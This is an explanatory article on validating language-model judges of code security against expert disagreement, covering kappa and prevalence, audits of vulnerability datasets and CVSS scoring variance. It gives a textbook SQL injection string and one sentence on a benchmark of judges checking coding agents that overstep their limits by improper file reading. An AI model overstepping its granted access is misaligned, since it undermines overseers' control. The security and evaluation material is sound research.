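# Validating language model judges of code security against expert reviewer disagreement

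## What does a security judge decide, and how is its agreement with experts measured?

A security judge is a language model that assesses the security of code, or a flaw that someone has reported in it. Researchers and software firms use them because expert reviewers are slow and expensive, and models now write more code than any team of reviewers could read. The usual way to validate a judge is to give the same items to human experts and count how often the answers match. The same percentage of matches can describe a good judge or a poor one, depending on what the judge had to decide and how much of the sample was vulnerable.

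### A vulnerability and the schemes that describe it

Suppose a web shop lets customers search their own invoices by title. The program builds its database query by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE owner = '" + user + "' AND title = '" + title + "'"
```

If the customer maria types `May`, the database returns her invoice titled "May". If she types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after the x ends the title early, and the rest of her input becomes part of the command. The database then looks for rows where the owner is maria and the title is x, or where "a" equals "a". The last condition is true for every row, so maria receives every customer's invoices.

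A customer who searches for "children's books" will get an error from the same line because of the apostrophe. That is an ordinary bug, but the line is also a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property, here the confidentiality of other people's data. The standard repair is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with placeholders and passes the values separately, so the database never treats user input as a command.

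This flaw is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. The worked example on the catalogue's page for it, MITRE's *CWE-89*, exploits the quotation mark in the same way.

CWE catalogues types of weakness, while the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives an identifier to each publicly known vulnerability in a particular product. For instance, CVE-2026-26988 is a SQL injection in LibreNMS, a network monitoring tool. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-26988 Detail*, LibreNMS split the user's input into an address and a prefix, then inserted the prefix into a query without checking it. The security vendor Kodem notes in *CVE-2026-26988* that the code for older IPv4 addresses at least tries to pass its values separately from the query.

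Assigning a CVE identifier requires judgment. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, an assigner who cannot clearly decide should lean towards issuing the identifier. The rules allow for disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability, and experts often disagree.

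The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a set of answers about a vulnerability into a severity score from 0 to 10. GitHub, which scored the LibreNMS flaw, answered that an attacker could exploit it over the network, with little difficulty, and without an account or any action by another user. It rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity as high, and the harm to availability and to other systems as none. Those answers produce a score of 9.3, which is critical in the current version of CVSS. The severity bands are none (0), low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and up). NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* cautions that severity is not risk and that the score depends on what the scorer knows. NVD's analysts assume the worst where details are missing, so a vulnerability published with no details gets a 10.

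### Four judging tasks

In this field, "judge" refers to at least four jobs, and a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others.

One task is search, in which a model receives a body of code and looks for flaws that nobody has pointed out. It returns a list of findings of any length. Without a fixed set of items, researchers cannot count the places where the model and an expert both passed over safe code, so agreement in the usual sense is undefined unless someone first divides the code into units. Researchers tend instead to count how many known flaws the model found and how many of its findings were false.

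Deciding whether given code is vulnerable is a different task, with a fixed set of items and usually a yes-or-no answer. Benchmarks of code generation depend on it. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting models to write safer Python, partly on a set of 73 tasks called RiskyPy. They could not measure success on RiskyPy with static analysers, which scan source code for suspicious patterns without running it, because its makers had picked tasks whose solutions raised analyser alarms, and several of the methods took guidance from the same analysers. Instead, a judge built on GPT-5.1 decided whether each program contained a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. Using these verdicts, the team found that one model's share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5%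 to 64.4% with the best of their own methods.

A judge's verdict can be more detailed than yes or no. In *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark of cryptographic code, GPT-4o labels each program with one or more of 58 types of vulnerability. A judge can also filter reported flaws. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents write new rules for static analysers, and a judge separates real flaws from false alarms in the resulting warnings. Across software engineering, model judges are most often used to score generated code, though mostly for correctness. Of the 42 studies that He, Shi and colleagues reviewed in *From Code to Courtroom* (2025), 27 used judges to score generated code, and one had a model grade explanations of vulnerabilities.

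A matching judge is given a reported flaw and a record of a known flaw, and decides whether the two are the same. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), five auditing methods searched code for flaws, and a separate judge compared their findings with evidence about known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 of the findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. Both of the judge's errors were rejections of true matches. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) has a related set-up, in which a judge decides whether an agent's proof-of-concept input triggers the target flaw. The judge credited 455 successes, 451 of them correctly, and missed 13 real ones.

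These figures are probably high in large part because comparing a finding with a known record takes much less judgment than deciding from the code alone whether anything is wrong with it. A judge's 96% agreement on matching does not measure its ability to find the flaw in the first place.

When rating severity, the judge assumes the flaw exists and either answers the CVSS questions or picks a severity band directly. Its answers lie on an ordered scale, which has 101 possible scores according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, so some errors are larger than others. For example, rating a critical flaw "high" is a smaller mistake than rating it "low".

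### Observed agreement and kappa

Observed agreement, written p_o, is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. The raters may be two experts, or a judge and an expert. An expert label is one reviewer's verdict on one item, given before discussing it with other reviewers. A reference label is the answer researchers score the judge against, which may come from one expert, a panel, a test or a known record.

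Two people who label code at random will also agree some of the time. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, keeping their own overall shares of "vulnerable" and "safe". The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance.

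An invented example shows how much the mix of items matters. Two reviewers label 100 programs and agree on 90. Each reviewer labels five of the 10 disputed programs "vulnerable."

| Sample | Both say vulnerable | Both say safe | Disputed | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Vulnerable code rare | 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| No shared positives | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

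In the balanced sample, each reviewer calls 50 programs vulnerable, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the sample where vulnerable code is rare, each reviewer calls only 10 programs vulnerable, so chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

The reviewers may be just as accurate as before. Suppose each of them correctly labels 94.7% of vulnerable programs (their sensitivity) and 94.7% of safe programs (their specificity), and that they err independently. If half of the programs are vulnerable, the expected counts are those of the balanced sample. If about 5% are, the expected counts are 5, 85 and 10. Only prevalence, the share of items in the sample that are vulnerable, has changed. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa against prevalence for pairs of equally accurate raters, and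 in every scenario the distortion becomes evident once prevalence passes 60%. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the curve is symmetrical, so the same happens below 40%.

Statisticians call this a paradox, and some attribute it to a flaw in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that kappa does not reflect raters' expertise when two raters both say "safe" most of the time because they correctly recognise that most items are safe. An alternative coefficient, AC1, stays close to observed agreement in such samples. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found this even for a table like the last row above, where kappa is negative.

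The kappa of 0.44 still matters, because the two reviewers in that sample flag 15 programs between them but agree on only 5. Under the assumptions above, half of each reviewer's flags are false alarms. AC1 for the same counts is about 0.88, so the false alarms are not apparent from it. Kappa is a fair summary of how reliable the labels are in this particular sample, though it is a poor measure of how good the reviewers are.

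*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) shows this effect in judges that check whether coding agents overstep their limits. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that almost never occurred, even though raw agreement on those two was high. The matching study's agreement on 48 of 50 findings is ambiguous for the same reason. Its kappa would be 0.86 if 10 of the findings were true matches, but 0.65 if only 4 were.

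The gap between raw agreement and kappa is sometimes explained incorrectly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a test in which judges compare chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and attributes the gap to balanced labels. But balanced labels lower chance agreement, which is 0.50 when there are two labels. The paper's best judge has an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 0.69, which suggests that the labels are lopsided.

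Percent agreement and kappa can rank the same comparisons differently. Lunghi and colleagues had two experienced software engineers label 50 RiskyPy programs. They report that the judge agreed with the first engineer on 74% of the programs (kappa 0.463) and with the second on 72% (kappa 0.467). Kappa is higher for the second engineer because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is lower for that engineer. The reported figures imply that the judge called 29 programs secure. The first engineer called 30 secure, so chance predicts 52% agreement with the judge. The second called 17 secure, which lowers the prediction to 47%.

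### Relatives of kappa, and the words people attach to them

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a fixed number of raters greater than two, such as the three annotators in *CheckerBench*. Weighted kappa is for ordered answers and counts larger gaps more heavily. With the quadratic weights that *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used, a gap of three severity bands would count nine times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and several kinds of scale, even when some raters skipped some items.

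*Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the prevalence effect as common to all kappa-like measures. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. A pooled coefficient can also combine results from different tasks. *CheckerBench* reports a kappa of 0.852 over 600 comparisons between judge and humans, based on an observed agreement of 0.9267 and a chance agreement of 0.5060. The labels are close to balanced, so prevalence is not a problem here. However, only 200 of the comparisons concern whether a warning is real, while the other 400 concern the quality of the agents' work.

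Many papers describe agreement coefficients with words such as "moderate", but they apply these words to different ranges. *CIPHER* reports a kappa of 0.772 between its judge and expert labels on 210 programs, and calls anything above 0.6 "substantial". *AdversaBench* (2026) calls the range from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate". *Rating Roulette* (2025) takes 0.8 as the accepted threshold for Krippendorff's alpha. The human raters on MT-Bench fall far below that threshold, with an alpha of 0.478, although they agreed 82.7% of the time. So a value of 0.77 is substantial, moderate or not good enough, depending on the paper, and none of these scales accounts for prevalence or item difficulty. It is more useful to compare the judge's coefficient with the same coefficient computed between the experts on the same items, because their disagreement limits how high a judge can score. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific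 Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* does this by comparing its judge's kappa with the ten pairwise values from its five annotators.

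## How often do experts agree that code is vulnerable?

Published kappas for experts deciding whether code is vulnerable range from 0.36 to 0.96. For functions from real projects, they mostly lie between 0.55 and 0.65, even when the experts could read the patch and often a report of the flaw. In a balanced sample, that means two experts disagree on about one function in five. Agreement is much higher when the code is short and the experts check it against a fixed list of weaknesses. It is probably lowest when reviewers have to find the flaws themselves, because many miss flaws that others notice.

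### Two audits of the same 70 functions

The most direct comparison uses BigVul, a dataset of about 189,000 C and C++ functions for training and testing vulnerability detectors. BigVul labels a function "vulnerable" if a patch for a known CVE changed it. This rule mislabels many functions. For instance, a patch that adds a buffer-size parameter to one function must also change every place that calls it, so the callers get the label too.

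Two teams have checked samples of these labels by hand. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) examined 70 functions labelled "vulnerable" in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) later examined 100, including the same 70, in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two sets of judgments to get a human baseline for their own automated audit. The two teams agreed on 77.1% of the shared functions. The agreement expected by chance is 48.9%, which gives a kappa of 0.55.

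In each team, two researchers judged every function separately and then settled their differences by discussion. The 77.1% therefore measures agreement between teams rather than between individual researchers.

The panels asked slightly different questions. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported vulnerability, and did not check whether anyone could exploit it. They tentatively accepted the label in ambiguous cases, such as a function that calls the vulnerable code. Risse and colleagues asked whether the function was the source of the vulnerability. If a fix could go in either a function or its caller, they counted only the called function as the source.

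The difference is visible in the counts. Croft and colleagues accepted 54.3% of the labels, which is 38 of 70. Together with the agreement figures, this implies that Risse and colleagues accepted 26, and the rest follows by arithmetic:

| | Risse and colleagues: vulnerable | Risse and colleagues: secure |
|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues: label correct | 24 | 14 |
| Croft and colleagues: label wrong | 2 | 30 |

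In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the same panel called the code vulnerable. That panel called 38 functions vulnerable and the other called 26, so they had to disagree on at least 12, and kappa could not exceed 0.66. Random slips would have split more evenly, so most of the disagreement looks like a difference in strictness, meaning how readily a rater calls code vulnerable when the case is doubtful.

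The 77.1% agreement may also be somewhat too high. BigVul has 10,900 functions labeled "vulnerable", and random samples of 70 and 100 would share less than one function on average, so the later team must have built on the earlier sample in some way. Zhang and Chen treat the two sets of labels as independent, but if the later researchers had seen the earlier verdicts, the figure would overstate how often two separate panels agree.

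### Agreement within a team

Both teams also measured how well their own members agreed before discussion. In the audit by Risse and colleagues, the two researchers agreed on 82% of 300 functions, with a kappa of 0.64. The functions came from BigVul and two similar datasets, Devign and DiverseVul, with 100 from each. One researcher had three years of security research experience, and the other had five and had helped discover three CVEs in the datasets. For each function, they read the patch and any CVE report and had 15 minutes to decide. The work took more than 150 hours.

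Croft and colleagues report a kappa of 0.627 between two authors with two to five years of security experience, apparently across all four datasets they sampled. Agreement was probably easier on one of these, Juliet, because its examples are artificial and the researchers found no wrong labels in it.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports almost the same level of agreement as the earlier result. It examines cases in which the work of AI agents passes its tests but may leave a security flaw. Raters reached a kappa of 0.63, even though they could label doubtful cases as partial instead of choosing between true positive and false positive.

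So colleagues working separately agree only slightly more than two panels from different teams do. Discussion within a team probably corrects oversights, but it cannot resolve differences between teams over what counts as vulnerable.

Risse and colleagues report a much higher kappa, 0.96, on a second question, which was whether the vulnerability could be recognised from the function's code alone. They asked this only about the 151 functions they had found vulnerable, and their final answer was no for all of them. With labels that lopsided, kappa should be close to zero even at the 98% agreement they report. It comes to 0.96 if the other 149 functions count as an extra category on which the researchers already agreed. The reported kappa is therefore weak evidence that experts can reliably tell which functions need context.

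The experts in these audits reached kappas of about 0.63, but they could see the patch and knew that someone had reported or fixed a problem. A language model judge that sees only the function has a harder task, and these audits did not measure how well experts agree when they too see only the function.

### Several audits, one dataset

Audits of other datasets give a rougher measure of expert agreement. If different teams sample the same dataset and apply the same standard, they should find about the same share of its "vulnerable" labels correct.

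In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) audited several datasets while building a new one, PrimeVul. Three of them, including a senior security expert, examined 50 functions per dataset. They read each function before and after the patch, along with the commit message, the CVE entry and any developer discussion, then decided by majority vote. For datasets labelled without manual checking, they quoted an earlier audit by Chen and colleagues, the makers of DiverseVul. That audit found that 25% of labels were correct in BigVul, 47.8% in CrossVul, 51.7% in CVEfixes and 60% in DiverseVul.

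| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% | – |
| Devign | 80% | 47% | – | 24% |
| DiverseVul | – | 65% | 60% | – |

The Devign row has the widest spread. With samples of 70, 100 and 50 functions, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 69% to 88%, 38% to 57% and 14% to 37%, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the spread. It could easily explain the differences between the DiverseVul figures.

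Risse and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between their Devign figure and the 80% from Croft and colleagues. The first is that Croft and colleagues also audited "safe" labels, which are more often right. This seems to be a misreading, because Croft and colleagues write that they restricted the analysis to "vulnerable" labels. The second is that Croft and colleagues accepted "vulnerable" labels on functions that merely call vulnerable code, which fits their description of how they handled ambiguous cases.

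Ding and colleagues treated some doubtful cases in the opposite way. If a vulnerability spanned several functions and they could not tell whether one function alone was vulnerable, they labeled it non-vulnerable. Such choices could explain much of the gap between 80% and 24%, though the teams also had different members and samples.

Researchers disagree about how well people labeled the Devign dataset. Human reviewers checked whether each commit fixed a vulnerability. Croft and colleagues credit this check for the dataset's relatively good labels, while Ding and colleagues call the same annotations highly inaccurate and conclude that many commits marked as fixes do not fix a vulnerability. Risse and colleagues are closer to the second view, having traced 27 of the 50 wrong Devign labels in their sample to commits misidentified as security patches.

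The SVEN dataset did much better. It contains 1,606 functions, half of them vulnerable, which its makers selected and labelled by hand from noisier collections. Ding and colleagues accepted 94% of the "vulnerable" labels they sampled from it. This is close to a measure of agreement between two groups of experts, and the agreement is high. But the sample included only functions that the first group had called vulnerable, so it leaves out any vulnerable functions that group missed, and nobody can compute a kappa from it. SVEN also covers only nine types of weakness, and its makers may have favoured clear cases.

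Selection seems to affect how often reviewers agree with PrimeVul's labels. One of its two labelling rules keeps a function only if the patch changed no other function, and the other relies on the description in the National Vulnerability Database. Both rules exclude many of the functions that reviewers are likely to disagree about. Ding and colleagues accepted 86% and 92% of the resulting labels, though they were auditing their own dataset.

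### Short programs and fixed lists

Agreement is higher for small, self-contained programs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, tested ways of training language models to write safer code. Three security experts, averaging 7.3 years in software security, independently labelled 300 of the generated snippets as secure or insecure, using a common rubric that covered input validation, error handling, cryptography and authentication. Fleiss' kappa was 0.791. This means that pairs of experts agreed on an average of about 90% of the snippets if half were insecure, or about 93% if only a fifth were.

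The experts also rated the quality of the security reasoning, which required more interpretation. They agreed less on these ratings (kappa = 0.612) than on their verdicts.

Lee and colleagues also give agreement rates by type of flaw: 94.2% for injection, 81.6% for authentication problems and 78.1% for path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. These rates almost certainly measure how often the three experts agreed with static analysis tools, not with each other, because they come from a comparison between the experts' classification and three such tools, which agreed on 87.3% of cases overall. The rates suggest that the tools handle path traversal less well than injection, but they are not evidence that experts disagree about it.

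In that comparison, experts and tools disagreed on 12.7% of cases, but the reported false positives and false negatives add up to only 5.5%. The two percentages may use different denominators, so the breakdown is less reliable than the kappas.

The highest figure, a kappa of 0.962, comes from a user study of the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024). The 25 participants wrote C code for two tasks, a sign-in function and a program that processes a file of transactions. One author and a doctoral student then checked each solution for specific CWE types, 11 for the first task and 12 for the second. They had to discuss fewer than 5% of cases.

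Each solution therefore produced 11 or 12 yes-or-no answers, up to 575 in all. In the solutions that worked, roughly a third of the possible weaknesses were present, which puts chance agreement at about 55% and observed agreement near 98%. The labels varied enough for kappa to be meaningful, but the task was unusually well defined. The researchers had designed the problems so that particular weaknesses could occur, and supplied helper functions that kept the solutions similar. A rater could check each solution against a list of specific weaknesses, such as freeing the same memory twice.

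This is good evidence that two trained people can apply a definition consistently, but weaker evidence that they would agree on whether an unfamiliar program is secure. Reviewers can disagree even about short programs. The two software engineers who labelled 50 RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.361.

### When reviewers have to find the flaw

In the studies so far, someone had already chosen the code or the weakness to look for. Ordinary review is more open-ended, and two competent reviewers can produce different reports simply because they noticed different things.

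Thirty hired developers reviewed the same small web application, which had seven known vulnerabilities. These included SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. No developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they probably differed partly in how readily they flagged code, not just in skill.

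Reviewers can miss a flaw even after being told that one exists. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran an online experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional development experience. The code failed to handle input safely, a kind of flaw that the researchers consider easy to detect and fix. Many participants who missed it at first found it after a warning, but 60 still did not.

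If two of these participants are picked at random, there is about a 49% chance that one found the flaw in their final answer and the other did not. Two people answering by coin toss would disagree about as often, even though there was a single flaw and a right answer. A researcher who validated a judge against one of these participants would therefore get a very different result depending on which participant they used. Most of the participants were developers rather than security specialists, so the figure should not be generalized to expert reviewers.

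Participants also did better when the code came with a visible attack scenario. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues) later tested the effect of instructions on 150 participants. According to the summary in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023), explicitly asking reviewers to focus on security made them much more likely to find a vulnerability, and adding a security checklist brought no further improvement.

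The checklist's failure is compatible with the near-perfect agreement in the Copilot study, because the raters there had a list that fitted two known tasks and had to record an answer for every entry. Reviewers with a general checklist know what to think about but still have to find the relevant place in the code.

People rarely raise security in everyday code review. Yu and colleagues collected 432,585 review comments from four projects belonging to OpenStack, a cloud platform, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. A keyword search left 20,995 candidates, of which only 614 identified a security defect. When developers left such a defect unresolved, it was mainly because they disagreed with the reviewer or because the defect did not seem worth fixing at the time.

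The same work reports a kappa of 0.87 for the easier question of whether a comment is about security, rather than whether the code is vulnerable. Two authors each judged 200 comments, of which only a few may have been about security. For example, two raters who each flag eight of 200 comments, with seven in common, would get a kappa of 0.87. One author then labelled the remaining comments, consulting the other only when unsure.

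### Why the figures differ so much

The kappas in the table measure agreement on labels assigned before discussion, except in the top row, which compares the final verdicts of two teams.

| Source | Raters | Items | Question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Chen | two research teams | 70 functions | is the "vulnerable" label right? | 0.55 |
| Croft and colleagues | two authors | 70 functions per dataset | is the code relevant to the reported flaw? | 0.627 |
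| Risse and colleagues | two authors | 300 functions | is the function the source of the flaw? | 0.64 |
| Lunghi and colleagues | two software engineers | 50 short programs | is the program secure? | 0.361 |
| Lee and colleagues | three security experts | 300 snippets | is the code secure? | 0.791 |
| Asare and colleagues | an author and a doctoral student | solutions to two C tasks | is this listed weakness present? | 0.962 |

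No two rows differ in only one respect, so the table cannot establish how much each factor contributes. The wording of the question probably matters most, because in the audits of BigVul and Devign the answers changed with the definition even though the code was the same or came from the same source. The list in the Copilot study had the opposite effect because it specified in advance what the raters should look for.

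The effect of code length on agreement is harder to isolate. When Lee and colleagues compared generated code with human-written code, one model's output averaged under 11 lines. A function from BigVul, by contrast, may depend on thousands of lines elsewhere in a browser or an operating system. Reviewers of short code have less to look up and fewer places to disagree. But a short program can still omit information needed to judge whether it is safe, such as where its input comes from, which may help explain the low agreement figure for RiskyPy.

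Extra context can supply those facts, and raters in the patch-based audits had much of it. Most collections of code samples do not preserve this context. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 datasets of code samples and found only three that keep each sample in the unit in which the code is deployed. Agreement among raters who saw patches and CVE reports is therefore a poor guide to agreement on the bare functions that a benchmark gives to a judge.

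These figures may be inflated because most of the raters were co-authors of the paper that reported them. People who plan a study together share an understanding of its categories before they label anything. In the Copilot study, one of the two raters belonged to the team that had designed the tasks. Outside reviewers would have only the written instructions, so their kappa might be lower.

Discussion between raters is a sensible way to produce one good label, but once they have settled every difference, their labels agree completely and can't be used to tell how difficult the items were. The PrimeVul audit has a subtler form of this problem, because the security expert led a discussion before the vote whenever one of the three annotators was unsure. The votes on the hardest functions were therefore not independent, and a count of split votes would underestimate the disagreement.

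Evidence on practising security reviewers is especially thin. The three experts in the study by Lee and colleagues come closest to that description, while the other raters were mainly researchers, students and software engineers. No study here clearly used practising security reviewers and also published each person's labels from before discussion. This gap is part of a wider neglect of data quality. In a collection of 1,522 papers, Nong and colleagues found that no aspect of data quality, including label evidence, was the main subject of more than 14 studies. Other researchers usually get only a single kappa value and one final label per item, so they cannot tell which items the experts disagreed on or whether a language model judge makes errors on the same items.

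## How often do experts agree on how severe a vulnerability is?

In a survey of 196 people who use CVSS at work, two users scoring the same flaw chose the same severity band about 41% of the time on average, and came within one band of each other about 84% of the time. When some of them rated flaws again nine months later, they chose a different band in 43% of cases. The survey concentrated on flaws that experts find hard to score, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher. But organisations that publish severity scores also often disagree, so a single published score is a weak reference label for validating a language model judge.

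### How eight answers become a score

CVSS version 3.1, which the survey used, calculates its base score from eight metrics. Attack vector is whether the attacker can be anywhere on the network or must be on an adjacent network, on the machine itself or physically present. Attack complexity is whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Privileges required is what kind of account the attacker needs, and user interaction is whether someone else has to do something, such as click a link. Three more metrics rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The last, scope, is whether the harm reaches beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component.

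Each answer stands for a number. High harm is 0.56, low harm 0.22 and no harm 0. If scope does not change, the formula is:

```
impact base    = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
impact         = 6.42 × impact base
exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction
score          = impact + exploitability, at most 10, rounded up to one decimal
```

If scope changes, the formula uses a different curve for impact, lowers the score less when an attack requires privileges, and multiplies the total by 1.08. A flaw that causes no harm scores 0.

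The survey in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2024) included CVE-2020-3184, a SQL injection vulnerability in a Cisco management tool. The attacker needs an administrator's login but can then read, change or delete data. Rating the harm as high on all three counts gives an impact base of 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915 and an impact score of 5.87. The exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 1.23. The total of 7.11 rounds up to 7.2, which is high severity.

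Changing a single answer is often enough to move this flaw into another band. The team's data file, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results* (2023), gives the number of raters who chose each answer:

| Answer that differs from NVD's | Raters who chose it (of 97) | Resulting score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 7.2 | high |
| scope changes | 34 | 9.1 | critical |
| no account needed | 3 | 9.8 | critical |
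| an ordinary account is enough | 17 | 8.8 | high |
| another user must act | 16 | 6.8 | medium |

The description stated that the attacker needs valid administrator credentials, yet 20 raters chose a lower requirement. Professionals who publish scores make the same kind of mistake. In *Who to Trust?*, Baines describes CVE-2022-36446, a flaw in the server administration tool Webmin. NVD scored it at 9.8, treating the attack as if it required no login. The attack does require one, and correcting this lowers the score to 7.2.

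### Eight flaws and 196 raters

Wunder and colleagues recruited people who were using CVSS to score vulnerabilities at the time. Their median experience with the system was five years. Each participant scored four randomly assigned flaws out of eight, working from short descriptions. Two of the eight help an attacker but do no harm by themselves: a server that reveals its software version ("banner disclosure") and a session cookie without the HTTPOnly flag, which stops scripts from reading the cookie.

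The last two columns of this table, calculated from the counts, give the chance that two randomly chosen raters picked the same band and the chance that they picked bands no more than one step apart.

| Flaw | Published score | None / low / medium / high / critical | Same band | Within one band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | 6.1 medium | 3 / 3 / 49 / 31 / 11 | 37% | 80% |
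| Stored cross-site scripting | 5.4 medium | 1 / 3 / 44 / 37 / 12 | 36% | 84% |
| SQL injection | 7.2 high | 0 / 0 / 25 / 52 / 20 | 39% | 89% |
| Banner disclosure | 5.3 medium | 9 / 6 / 68 / 11 / 3 | 51% | 78% |
| Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | 7.8 high | 0 / 2 / 25 / 65 / 7 | 50% | 93% |
| Google Chrome, malicious PDF | 8.8 high | 3 / 2 / 21 / 64 / 9 | 47% | 87% |
| Banking app, unchecked certificates | 7.4 high | 0 / 4 / 44 / 41 / 10 | 37% | 87% |
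| Missing HTTPOnly flag | 6.1 medium | 7 / 18 / 46 / 26 / 2 | 32% | 77% |

Overall, 55% of the ratings fell in the same band as the published score. For the banking app, more raters chose medium than high, the published band.

Fleiss' kappa for the severity bands is about 0.07 in one group of raters and 0.06 in the other, which is barely above chance. These values are probably lower because the flaws are close in severity, with all eight published scores between 5.3 and 8.8.

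The researchers focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope because experts they consulted had named these as common causes of disagreement. The Acrobat and Chrome flaws show why attack vector is difficult to rate, since both require the victim to open a malicious PDF. Under CVSS guidance, the Chrome flaw is a network attack because the browser itself fetches the file, while the Acrobat flaw is local because another program has already delivered it. About 70% of raters followed the guidance for Chrome and 60% for Acrobat. Choosing the wrong attack vector changes either score by a full point, but doesn't change the severity band for these two flaws.

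Raters disagreed about whether cross-site scripting requires user interaction. In the reflected kind, the malicious code is in a link that the victim must click, and 75% of raters correctly answered that interaction is required. In the stored kind, the code is stored on the website and runs for everyone who visits. Under the guidance, the visit itself counts as interaction, but only 59% of raters counted it.

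Raters did worse on scope. Under the guidance, scope changes for the two cross-site scripting flaws, and 39% of raters said it did. It does not change for the SQL injection and the two PDF flaws, but 35% to 39% said it did. Raters were therefore about equally likely to say that scope changed whether or not it does under the guidance. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Version 4.0 of CVSS has since dropped scope and scores harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately. That may have reduced the disagreement, but these results cannot show whether it did.

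The two weaknesses that do no harm by themselves should arguably score 0, but more than 90% of raters scored each above 0. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to get a low score. When raters choose metric values to reach a severity they already have in mind, those values are no longer independent evidence of that severity.

### One flaw in detail

CVE-2019-20512, the reflected cross-site scripting flaw in the table, affects Open edX, a platform for online courses. It lets an attacker without an account insert code through part of a web address. NVD's answers give it a score of 6.1.

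The 97 raters form 4,656 possible pairs. In 1,702 of them, or 37%, both people chose the same band, and in another 2,016 they chose neighbouring bands, so 80% of pairs were within one band of each other. Most of the larger gaps, 539 pairs, are between medium and critical. No verdict can match both members of a pair who disagree, so these counts also limit how well any judge could score against these raters.

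The individual answers show where the spread comes from:

| Metric | Answers | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | network 93, local 3, physical 1 | 92% |
| Privileges required | none 92, low 5 | 90% |
| Attack complexity | low 85, high 12 | 78% |
| User interaction | required 73, none 24 | 62% |
| Scope | unchanged 59, changed 38 | 52% |
| Availability | none 61, low 25, high 11 | 47% |
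| Integrity | low 52, high 34, none 11 | 42% |
| Confidentiality | low 48, high 35, none 14 | 39% |

Raters agreed least on the three kinds of harm, which were not among the metrics the researchers had singled out. The lower agreement is partly because the harm metrics have three possible answers rather than two, but these metrics also have a large effect on the score. A rater who differs from NVD only in rating the harm to confidentiality and integrity as high gets 9.3, which is critical, while one who differs only on scope gets 5.4, which is still medium.

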